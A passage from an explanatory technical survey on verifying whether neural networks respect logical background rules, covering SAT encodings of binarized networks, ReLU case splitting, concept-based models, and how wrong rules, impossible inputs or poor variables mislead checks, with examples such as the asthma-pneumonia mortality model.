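The neuron h₁ outputs 0 only for a penguin that is not a bird, where the sum is −0.8. Similarly, h₂ outputs 0 only for something that flies and is not a bird. The last neuron needs both of the others, since neither 0.7 nor 0.5 reaches 1. The network is therefore equivalent to three formulas:

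h₁ ↔ bird ∨ ¬penguin

h₂ ↔ bird ∨ ¬flies

accept ↔ h₁ ∧ h₂

Each formula takes three clauses. For h₁ they are ¬h₁ ∨ bird ∨ ¬penguin, h₁ ∨ ¬bird and h₁ ∨ penguin.

To check penguin → bird, the checker adds *penguin*, ¬*bird* and *accept* to the nine clauses. *Accept* forces h₁ to be true, and h₁ and *penguin* together force *bird* to be true. This contradicts ¬*bird*, so there is no solution and the network respects the rule. The proof doesn't use *flies*, so it holds whether *flies* is true or false.

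To check penguin ∧ flies → ⊥, the checker adds *penguin*, *flies* and *accept* instead. As before, *bird* must be true, but now nothing contradicts it. The solution is {penguin, bird, flies}, the same violation as in the full table of eight interpretations.

Every step in these two checks was forced, as in forward chaining. In a larger network, the solver usually has to guess some values and undo the guesses that lead to a contradiction. The number of guesses can grow exponentially, as expected for a co-NP-complete problem.

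A SAT solver accepts any clause, Horn or not. The checker can therefore add sunny ∨ not-sunny, which requires at least one of the two to be true. Horn rules can express only the other half of negation, that the two are not both true. For the medical data, the checker can require exactly one interval per feature, so that the solver does not return a patient whose haemoglobin is both low and high.

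A solver can also detect vacuous proofs. After proving *penguin* → *bird*, the checker removes ¬*bird* and uses the solver to search for an interpretation that contains *penguin* and that the network accepts. Here the solver returns {*penguin*, *bird*}. If no such interpretation existed, the network would satisfy the rule only because it rejects every interpretation that contains *penguin*.

### Networks with binary weights

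In a binarized neural network, almost all the weights are −1 or 1, and so are the outputs of the neurons. Such networks need little memory, which makes them useful on small devices. They are also easy to express in logic. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, translated them exactly into clauses and believed they were the first to do so for a deep network.

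One of their examples is a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that first computes x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. It then rescales the result by adding 0.1, multiplying by 0.12, dividing by 2 and adding 0.1 again. It outputs 1 if the final number is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. The translation has three steps:

1. Move all the constants to one side. The neuron outputs 1 exactly when x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27.
2. Round the threshold up to −1. This changes nothing, because x₁ − x₂ is always a whole number.
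3. Replace −1 and 1 with false and true. The condition becomes "at least one of x₁ and ¬x₂ is true".

If x₁ is *bird* and x₂ is *penguin*, this is the formula for h₁.

Every neuron in such a network becomes a condition of the form "at least D of these m literals are true". Without extra variables, "at least 50 of 100" would take about 10²⁹ clauses. Narodytska and colleagues instead add a variable r(i, j) that means "at least j of the first i literals are true". If lᵢ is the i-th literal, then

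r(i, j) ↔ (lᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1)) ∨ r(i−1, j).

This takes about 5,000 extra variables and a few clauses for each. The same method would make some specifications much shorter. For example, requiring at least 10 of 20 symptoms takes 184,756 Horn rules, but only about 200 extra variables with this method.

Narodytska and colleagues tested a network that recognises handwritten digits with 95.7% accuracy. It has hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons, and its translation averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. For each of 200 images, they asked whether changing every pixel by at most one level of grey could change the network's answer. The solver settled 180 cases within the five-minute limit, taking 77 seconds on average.

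They also trained a network on digits with photographs in the background and allowed larger changes. The solver's results on 200 of those images were:

| Largest change per pixel | Proved that the answer cannot change | Found a change that alters the answer | Not settled in five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 87 | 93 |
| 5 | 3 | 101 | 96 |

The number of unsettled cases rises steeply as the solver has to cover more inputs. Questions about small changes to a single image cover fewer inputs than a typical Horn rule. The network first converts each pixel to −1 or 1, so a change of a few grey levels can affect only the pixels near the cut-off. A Horn rule fixes only the variables it mentions and leaves the rest free, so the times for single images are a poor guide to the time needed to prove a short Horn rule.

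### Compiling the whole network

Someone with many rules to check can translate the network once into a form that makes later checks easy. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) converts binarized networks into binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees that test the variables in a fixed order and merge identical branches. Building a diagram can take a long time, but checking a rule against it is then usually fast. The diagram also gives the exact number of violations, and therefore the violation rate, which is missing from Persia and Ozaki's results.

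An earlier method built these diagrams with an Angluin-style learner. It answered membership queries by running the network and equivalence queries with a SAT solver. Unlike a test on a random batch, the solver's check proves equivalence, so the finished diagram matches the network exactly on the inputs covered. A Horn learner could use a solver in the same way, but the earlier method was slow. Zhang and colleagues report that it took 403 seconds for a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, even though it covered only inputs that differed from one image in at most six pixels. Their own tool translates the neurons directly and took about three seconds for a slightly larger network.

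Only about 83 million inputs lie within six pixels of a given 64-pixel image, out of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ in total. A short Horn rule needs something closer to the full set. Zhang and colleagues tried to compile five small digit classifiers for all possible inputs:

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12% | almost none |
| 16 | 32 | 29% | 0.8 seconds |
| 16 | 96 | 25% | 28 seconds |
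| 36 | 25 | 27% | 3 hours |
| 64 | 10 | 49% | unfinished after 8 hours |

Guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so the four networks that the tool compiled completely were poor classifiers. For the smallest ones, trying every interpretation is faster than using a diagram. Sixteen inputs have 65,536 interpretations, which a checker could try in under a tenth of a second at a million runs per second. With 36 inputs, trying them all would take 19 hours, so the diagram is faster.

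Exact counts are still valuable where they are possible. Zhang and colleagues compared their exact counts with those from an approximate counter set to be within a factor of 1.8 of the truth at least 80% of the time. The approximate counter was within that factor in 89 of 115 cases, or 77%.

Other researchers tried different solvers on binarized networks. In *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020) extended Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to networks that mix binarized and ordinary parts. In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) described a network as linear inequalities over whole numbers. They tested their method on digit classifiers and an aircraft collision-avoidance controller, and suggested that faster verification may justify the extra difficulty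 of training a binarized network.

A solver may also contain bugs. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network, but an answer of "no solution" is harder to confirm. In certified reasoning, the solver produces evidence that a separate program can check. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to these networks.

### Splitting cases in ReLU networks

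The neurons in an ordinary network output real numbers, so clauses over true-or-false variables no longer describe it exactly. But each ReLU neuron is either active, with a positive output, or inactive, with an output of 0. Fixing which neurons are active leaves only linear inequalities, as in Wurm's certificates. Checking every combination of active and inactive neurons is difficult because k neurons have up to 2^k of them.

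Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by computing bounds. Take a small network with two ReLU neurons:

u = ReLU(2·flies − penguin)

v = ReLU(penguin − 2·flies)

The network accepts if u + v + 2·bird − 1.5·penguin ≥ 0. To check penguin → bird, the verifier sets *penguin* to 1 and *bird* to 0 and lets *flies* take any value from 0 to 1. The total is then u + v − 1.5, which is at most 0.5 because u and v each lie between 0 and 1. This bound does not prove the rule, because the network would accept at a total of 0.5.

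The bound is too loose because u and v cannot both be 1. The verifier therefore splits the problem by the mode of u:

- If u is active, then v = 0 and u is at most 1, so the total is at most −0.5.
- If u is inactive, then u = 0 and v is at most 1, so the total is again at most −0.5.

The network rejects in both cases, which proves the rule. If the bounds on one case were still too loose, the verifier would split it again on another neuron. If the first bound had been below 0, no split would have been needed. Tighter bounds mean fewer splits, but they take longer to compute. Zhang and colleagues list many ways to compute them, from simple intervals to more complex shapes that record how neurons depend on one another.

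According to Narodytska and colleagues, the networks in Katz and colleagues' collision-avoidance work had 300 ReLU neurons each. That allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations of modes, so a solver can complete a proof only if it can rule out nearly all of them without examining each one. Persia and Ozaki's medical network had only 104 hidden neurons. It had far more inputs than a collision-avoidance network, which has five, but each patient's rule fixes about 40 of the original variables. If its neurons were ReLUs, a solver might have been able to check the planted rules directly, although nobody seems to have tried.

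### Rules about neurons inside the network

A long proof can sometimes be split at a middle layer of the network into two shorter ones. In the three-neuron example, penguin → bird follows from two simpler facts. Any input that is a penguin but not a bird turns h₁ off, and the network rejects every input that turns h₁ off. The first fact concerns only the neurons up to h₁, and the second only those after it.

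Nobody knows in advance which pattern of neurons to use in a trained network. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that looks for one. It runs the network on many examples and records the values of the neurons in a chosen layer, or just whether each one is on or off. It then trains a decision tree to predict the network's behaviour from those records. Each path through the tree that leads to a single outcome becomes a rule, such as "if these neurons are on and those are off, the answer is 2". The tool then passes the rule to the solver Marabou to check, since a pattern that holds for every example may fail on other inputs.

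Gopinath and colleagues demonstrated this on a digit classifier with two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by layers of 32 and 10 neurons. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. For a rule about the digit 2, it proved within 20 minutes that the network would not output 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 instead, but timed out on 0, 1 and 3.

The rule for 5 was probably much easier because it concerns the layer of ten neurons, which appears to hold the final scores for the ten digits. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit on each of the other nine scores. Eight of those limits are below 2,202.6, so the rule guarantees that 5 scores higher than every digit except 9. The rule for 2 concerns the layer of 32 neurons and is a better test of the solver.

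The proofs also cover fewer inputs than the rules do. For each pixel, Prophecy takes the lowest and highest values among the training images that fit the rule, and Marabou considers only images within those limits. Prophecy limits the neurons' values in the same way. If the proof fails, the tool restricts the neurons to their values for one training image, and if that fails too, it restricts the pixels to the same image. The last attempt always succeeds because it only confirms how the network already classified that image, so a proof may cover just one input.

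Gopinath and colleagues also used the tool on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. They searched 263,168 neuron values for patterns that would predict whether CLIP could tell a car from a truck. The rules they found were right for every training image that fitted them. On new images, the main rule for correct answers was right 67% of the time, and the main rule for errors only 36%. They tested these rules but didn't try to prove them, and the drop in accuracy shows how unreliable such rules can be without a proof.

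### Rules about human concepts

An expert on birds wants to state rules about wings and beaks, but a network that classifies photographs takes pixels as input. A concept-based model makes such rules possible by first predicting concepts such as *black-wings* and then using them to reach its answer. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) presents one called H-CMR, which also learns readable rules linking the concepts.

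H-CMR uses a neural network, the encoder, to predict a few basic concepts from an image. Its memory holds several learned rules for each of the other concepts, and a second neural network selects which of a concept's rules to apply to each image. Debot and colleagues explain how a solver could use the memory to check a constraint such as "if the wings are black, they are not white", but they do not report running such a check.

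Suppose the memory holds these two rules for *white-wings*:

pale ∧ ¬black-wings → white-wings

seabird ∧ ¬black-wings → white-wings

H-CMR treats a concept as false if the selected rule's conditions are not met. If *black-wings* is true, neither rule's conditions are met, so *white-wings* is false whichever rule the model selects. This proves black-wings ∧ white-wings → ⊥ for every image without analysing the neural networks.

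Now suppose the second rule is only seabird → white-wings. For a seabird with black wings, the solver would report a violation in which the model chooses the second rule, even though the model might never choose that rule for such a bird. Debot and colleagues' encoding treats the choice of rule as a free variable, so the solver includes choices that the neural network may never make. A proof is therefore reliable, but an apparent violation needs checking on real images.

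The proof also requires the memory to connect the two concepts. If the encoder predicts *black-wings* and *white-wings* each directly from the image, no rule prevents it from predicting both at once, and proving the constraint requires verifying the encoder.

A successful proof concerns only the model's labels. It shows that the model never labels a bird as having both black and white wings, but not that the wing colour it predicts is correct. If a shadow causes the encoder to predict black wings, the labels will satisfy the rule but be wrong. The accuracy of the concept predictions still has to be measured on labelled images.

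Prophecy has the same limitation when its rules involve human concepts. Its users can replace "the answer is 5" with a feature that people have labelled in the images, and the tool then finds neurons that predict this feature. Marabou can prove what follows from a pattern of neurons, but it has no definition of the feature, so the evidence linking the neurons to the feature comes from labelled examples.

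### When to sample and when to prove

A solver is most useful for finding violations too rare for random sampling to catch. If it finishes, it will find a violation if one exists. But a solver that runs out of time may give no information, whereas 300 samples without a violation at least limit how common violations can be. Sampling first therefore makes sense, since it takes little computation and exposes frequent violations. The solver can then check the rules for which sampling found no violations.

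The solver also needs the network's weights, while sampling only requires permission to run the network. If a company offers its model through a website without revealing the weights, outsiders can sample it, but they have to trust the company's own proofs or ask for evidence they can check.

A proof applies only to the exact network the solver analysed. Developers often round a network's weights to make it smaller and faster. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that rounding can destroy properties the original network had. After any rounding or further training, the checker has to repeat the proof.

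Nobody seems to have published a proof that a large language model respects a background rule on every possible input. One obstacle is size. Marabou could not finish checking the rule for the digit 2 on a network with two small convolutional layers and 42 other neurons, and the smallest language models in the ontology tests have 7 billion parameters. Another obstacle is that nobody has an exact definition of which texts describe a penguin as something other than a bird, and the solver would need one to prove penguin → bird.

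A solver is unnecessary for a short, fixed list of sentences. Running every sentence through the model, as Ozaki and colleagues did with their 360 sentences, proves or refutes any rule about that list.

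## When the rules or the vocabulary are wrong

A solver can prove that a network breaks a rule, but not that the rule is right. The network may have made a mistake, or the rule may be false or too broad. The input may never occur, or the variables may describe it badly. Each cause needs a different correction, so someone has to find the cause before changing anything.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a program that extracted readable rules from the records learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

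The pattern was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the pattern to decide admissions might have sent such patients home without the care that had kept them alive. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too, and could not tell what else the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler model whose weights people can read and correct.

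A background rule could have exposed the problem without anyone reading the model:

asthma ∧ low-risk → ⊥

A checker would only have had to run the network on asthma patients and look for any it called low-risk. The rule that no asthma patient is low-risk may be stricter than doctors want, since it covers even the mildest cases. A two-copy rule is closer to the complaint. It requires that adding asthma to a patient's record never turn a high-risk answer into a low-risk one.

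An accuracy test would have missed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. The networks predicted who would die under that care, but the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. Caruana (2022) says such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. Whether a violation is an error can therefore depend on what the network is for. Better data would solve the problem, but Caruana (2017) notes that collecting it would be unethical, presumably because doctors would have to withhold care from asthma patients.

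The experts' rule may also be too crude, because a single variable for asthma would combine patients with stable asthma and patients having an acute attack, who may face quite different risks. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that among patients with severe sepsis, a different illness, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma and 35.3% of those having an acute attack. Only 17 patients were having an attack, so their rate is very uncertain. *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality* found that people with both asthma and pneumonia died at 1.56 times the rate of a control group. The controls were people without asthma in general, not pneumonia patients without asthma, so the pneumonia could explain the difference.

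### Exceptions, facts and stereotypes

Experts could allow for penguins by narrowing the rule bird → flies to bird ∧ not-penguin → flies, but they would need more conditions for other exceptions, such as ostriches, chicks and injured birds.

Even rules that look like definitions can have exceptions. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives pregnant → woman as an example of a medical constraint. A hospital that records transgender men as men may have a pregnant patient whose record violates this rule. If the network accepts that record, the rule needs correcting rather than the network.

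The rule mother ∧ male → ⊥ follows from the meaning of "mother", so it can be a background rule. The rule nurse ∧ male → ⊥, which the BERT models followed, reflects only a stereotype, so it belongs on a separate list of rules that the network should not entail. A program that extracts rules cannot sort them into these lists, because a model may follow both kinds without exception.

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) built a benchmark that separates factual gender from stereotypes. They tested the language models Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Olmo (7 billion) on prompts such as "The sister identifies as" and "The nurse identifies as". For each type of prompt, they looked for the smallest part of the network (a circuit) that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

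Veloso and Schütze report that Llama's circuits for stereotyped and factual gender overlap. The circuit for inferring gender from stereotyped words fully reproduced Llama's behaviour on prompts that began with a pronoun, and 83% of its behaviour on factually gendered words such as "sister". The other circuits did less well on stereotyped words, where the one for factually gendered words reproduced 71% of the behaviour and the one for pronouns only 42%.

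Veloso and Schütze then switched off the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers. The table shows how often each model preferred the stereotyped answer, and how often it preferred the correct answer to a factual prompt.

| Model | Neurons switched off | Stereotyped answers | Correct factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0 | 78.8% | 100% |
| Llama | 10 | 77.5% | 98.9% |
| Llama | 50 | 52.5% | 89.6% |
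| Olmo | 0 | 77.5% | 98.9% |
| Olmo | 10 | 65.0% | 97.3% |
| Olmo | 50 | 66.3% | 93.4% |

Switching off 50 neurons in Llama removed a third of the stereotyped answers, but the model then failed on about one factual prompt in ten. A test that covered only stereotypes would have shown only the improvement. Switching off ten neurons in Olmo worked better, cutting stereotyped answers by 12.5 percentage points and correct ones by less than two. But even one new failure on "mother" would break a rule the model had followed before. Anyone who repairs a network after a check should therefore test all the background rules again. The prompts were all in English, and both models are small, so larger ones may separate the two kinds of gender better.

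### Inputs that cannot occur

A solver may report a violation on an input that never occurs, such as a patient who is both under 40 and over 89. Gorji and Rubin faced the same problem in explaining a classifier's decisions. They define a reason for a decision as a set of feature values that guarantees it, none of which can be dropped. They treat the classifier's answer on an impossible input as undefined, so that it cannot affect the reasons. For example, if doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "drug A and not drug B" shortens to "drug A". *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) also discards inputs that violate a constraint.

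A checker can limit its search to possible inputs. Let φ be the network's formula, r a background rule and κ a formula that describes the possible inputs. An ordinary check looks for an input that satisfies φ and breaks r. A restricted check requires that input to satisfy κ as well, so the network passes if κ ∧ φ entails r.

The choice of κ can matter a great deal. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested three popular programs that explain a model's decisions by listing the features responsible. An explanation failed if a solver could find an input with the same values for those features but a different decision. They judged the explanations twice, first allowing all inputs and then only those that satisfied a set of background rules. These are the average results for binarized networks across 62 datasets:

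| Program | Correct, all inputs allowed | Correct, impossible inputs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | 58.9% | 95.0% |
| Anchor | 6.6% | 70.1% |

The large increases came from excluding counterexamples that broke the background rules. Excluding them could change a count of specification violations just as much, though Yu and colleagues did not count those.

The rules about possible inputs therefore have to be right, and Yu and colleagues extracted theirs from data. Their program keeps if-then rules that no training record breaks. The danger is visible in a small illustration with six people, where they use this rule:

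male ∧ not-in-family → separated

The rule fits the table, which contains only one such man, but it is false of men who live alone and never married. A check restricted by this rule would ignore all of these men.

On the real datasets, the extracted rules were about 99% accurate on new data, but the program found an average of about 2,000 rules per dataset. If each of 2,000 rules failed on 1% of new cases, the average case would break 20 of them. A checker who discarded every input that broke any rule could therefore discard a large share of the real cases.

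Limits set automatically can also be too loose. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) gives the example that a person's age lies between zero and the maximum human lifespan, but it infers the limits from data. The lower limit is the smallest value in the data or three standard deviations below the mean, whichever is lower. If the mean age is 40 and the standard deviation is 15, the lower limit is −5 years.

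Writing the constraints by hand is difficult even for a domain as simple as noughts and crosses. Gorji and Rubin first require that no square contain both an X and an O, which still allows a board with nine Xs. They then add that X must have either as many marks as O or one more. Both rules together allow a board where both players have three in a row, although a real game ends once one player does.

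### Using one rule for two purposes

Suppose a checker uses penguin → bird both to define the possible inputs and as the rule r to test. Then κ contains r, so κ ∧ φ entails r and every network passes, even one that accepts every interpretation. The same happens if κ contains penguin → seabird and seabird → bird, which together entail r. Forward chaining can detect whether κ entails r before the check.

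The network's task determines which rules may restrict the inputs. If the network predicts an outcome from a patient's record, rules about the record can restrict the inputs, and the checker should test the rules about the outcome. But if the network classifies whole descriptions as acceptable or not, it should reject a penguin that is not a bird, so the checker has to test penguin → bird. In that case, only facts about the encoding, such as that each feature falls in exactly one interval, should restrict the inputs.

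"Impossible" inputs can also reach a network through typing errors or faulty sensors. Gorji and Rubin assume this never happens. If it can happen, the checker needs a separate test of how the network responds to such inputs.

### Variables that misdescribe the input

For the 1990s pneumonia project, medical experts divided age into ten intervals, including 64–68 and 84–88. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on exact ages, and its predicted risk jumped slightly at 67 and 86. Both jumps fall inside an interval, so no rule about these intervals can describe them. The jump at 67 may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, while the one at 86 may be an artefact of the model. An expert who saw only the intervals would not know there were jumps to investigate.

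Interval boundaries can also cause false alarms. In Persia and Ozaki's smoking example, the "middle" interval starts above 50 packs a year. Suppose a network takes the exact number and treats smoking as a risk only above 55. It breaks a rule about middle-level smokers for anyone who smokes 51 to 55 packs, even though 50 was only a convenient cutoff. Testing only 125 packs, the midpoint of the interval, would show no violation. Testing values near both ends would reveal the difference, and an expert could then decide whether five packs matter.

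In the pneumonia records, the heart rate is 0 for 91% of patients, which means that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. An expert might reasonably write the rule slow-heart → high-risk and define a slow heart as one below 40 beats per minute. The rule would then apply to more than nine in ten patients, most of whom had no known heart problem. A network that correctly called them low-risk would break the rule thousands of times.

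If the network takes pixels or text, a concept detector has to supply the rule's variables, and the detector can make errors that no rule exposes. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies networks that satisfy the rules they train on while misreading the concepts. One of its constraints is that the network's readings of the digits 0 and 1 must add up to 1, which a network still satisfies if it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

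### Missing and conflicting rules

Caruana and colleagues trained a model using records of 14,199 patients from the 1990s project, and it again learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. It learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. If an expert had written a rule about asthma alone, a network could have passed the check and still endangered the other two groups.

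Missing rules about which inputs are possible make a network look worse than it is. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* used only eight sample cases for each of two sets of driving scenes. It notes that so few cases may miss constraints that rarely apply, which would inflate the shortcut count.

A network cannot avoid violations when the rules conflict. For example, a team might take asthma → high-risk from doctors and asthma → low-risk from hospital records. Any prediction about an asthma patient's risk then breaks one of the two rules, and the check counts this as the network's error. Forward chaining can find the conflict, but deciding which rule to delete requires someone who knows why the records show fewer deaths among asthma patients.

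### Reviewing, weighting and revising the rules

The most direct defence is to have an expert examine the counterexamples and decide whether the network, the rule, the input or the encoding is at fault. One bad rule can produce thousands of violations, so it makes sense to review a few of each rule's violations before reading the rest.

A pass also needs review if background rules restricted the inputs. Yu and colleagues have a procedure for explanations that a checker could adapt. It removes one background rule at a time and uses a solver to test whether the explanation still holds. If it does, the rule stays out. The explanation depends on the rules that remain, and a person can examine them. Adapted for checking, the procedure would show that a pass depended on, for example, the false rule about men who live alone.

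The pneumonia project is good evidence that review can catch a serious error, since one readable rule helped keep the neural networks out of a clinical trial. There is less evidence about what to do after finding an error. In Caruana and colleagues' later model, each feature has its own graph, so an expert can delete the effect of asthma or redraw it by hand. They do not report whether the edited model led to better decisions, and an ordinary neural network has no such graph to edit. Yu and colleagues do not test whether people can recognise a bad rule.

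Confidence weights can help an expert decide where to look first. Suppose a rule fails in 1% of real cases and the network breaks it in 4%. At most a quarter of the violations can be real exceptions, so at least three quarters are the network's errors. If the network breaks the rule in only 0.5% of cases, every violation could be an exception. But a weight estimated from data can be wrong for the same reason as the network. The hospital records would have strongly supported a rule that asthma lowers risk, because patients with asthma had lower risk in those records.

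Experts correcting a wrong rule may find it easier to judge cases than to state the missing condition. *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (2026) describes a method that learns constraints by questioning a source that can judge whether something is valid without being able to state the constraint behind it. Theory revision could use a doctor's verdicts on individual patients to find a missing condition. Nobody seems to have tried this on rules that a network had broken.

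Revision can only use existing variables. If the records do not distinguish stable asthma from an acute attack, no number of verdicts will produce a rule that does, so the hospital will have to start recording the difference.
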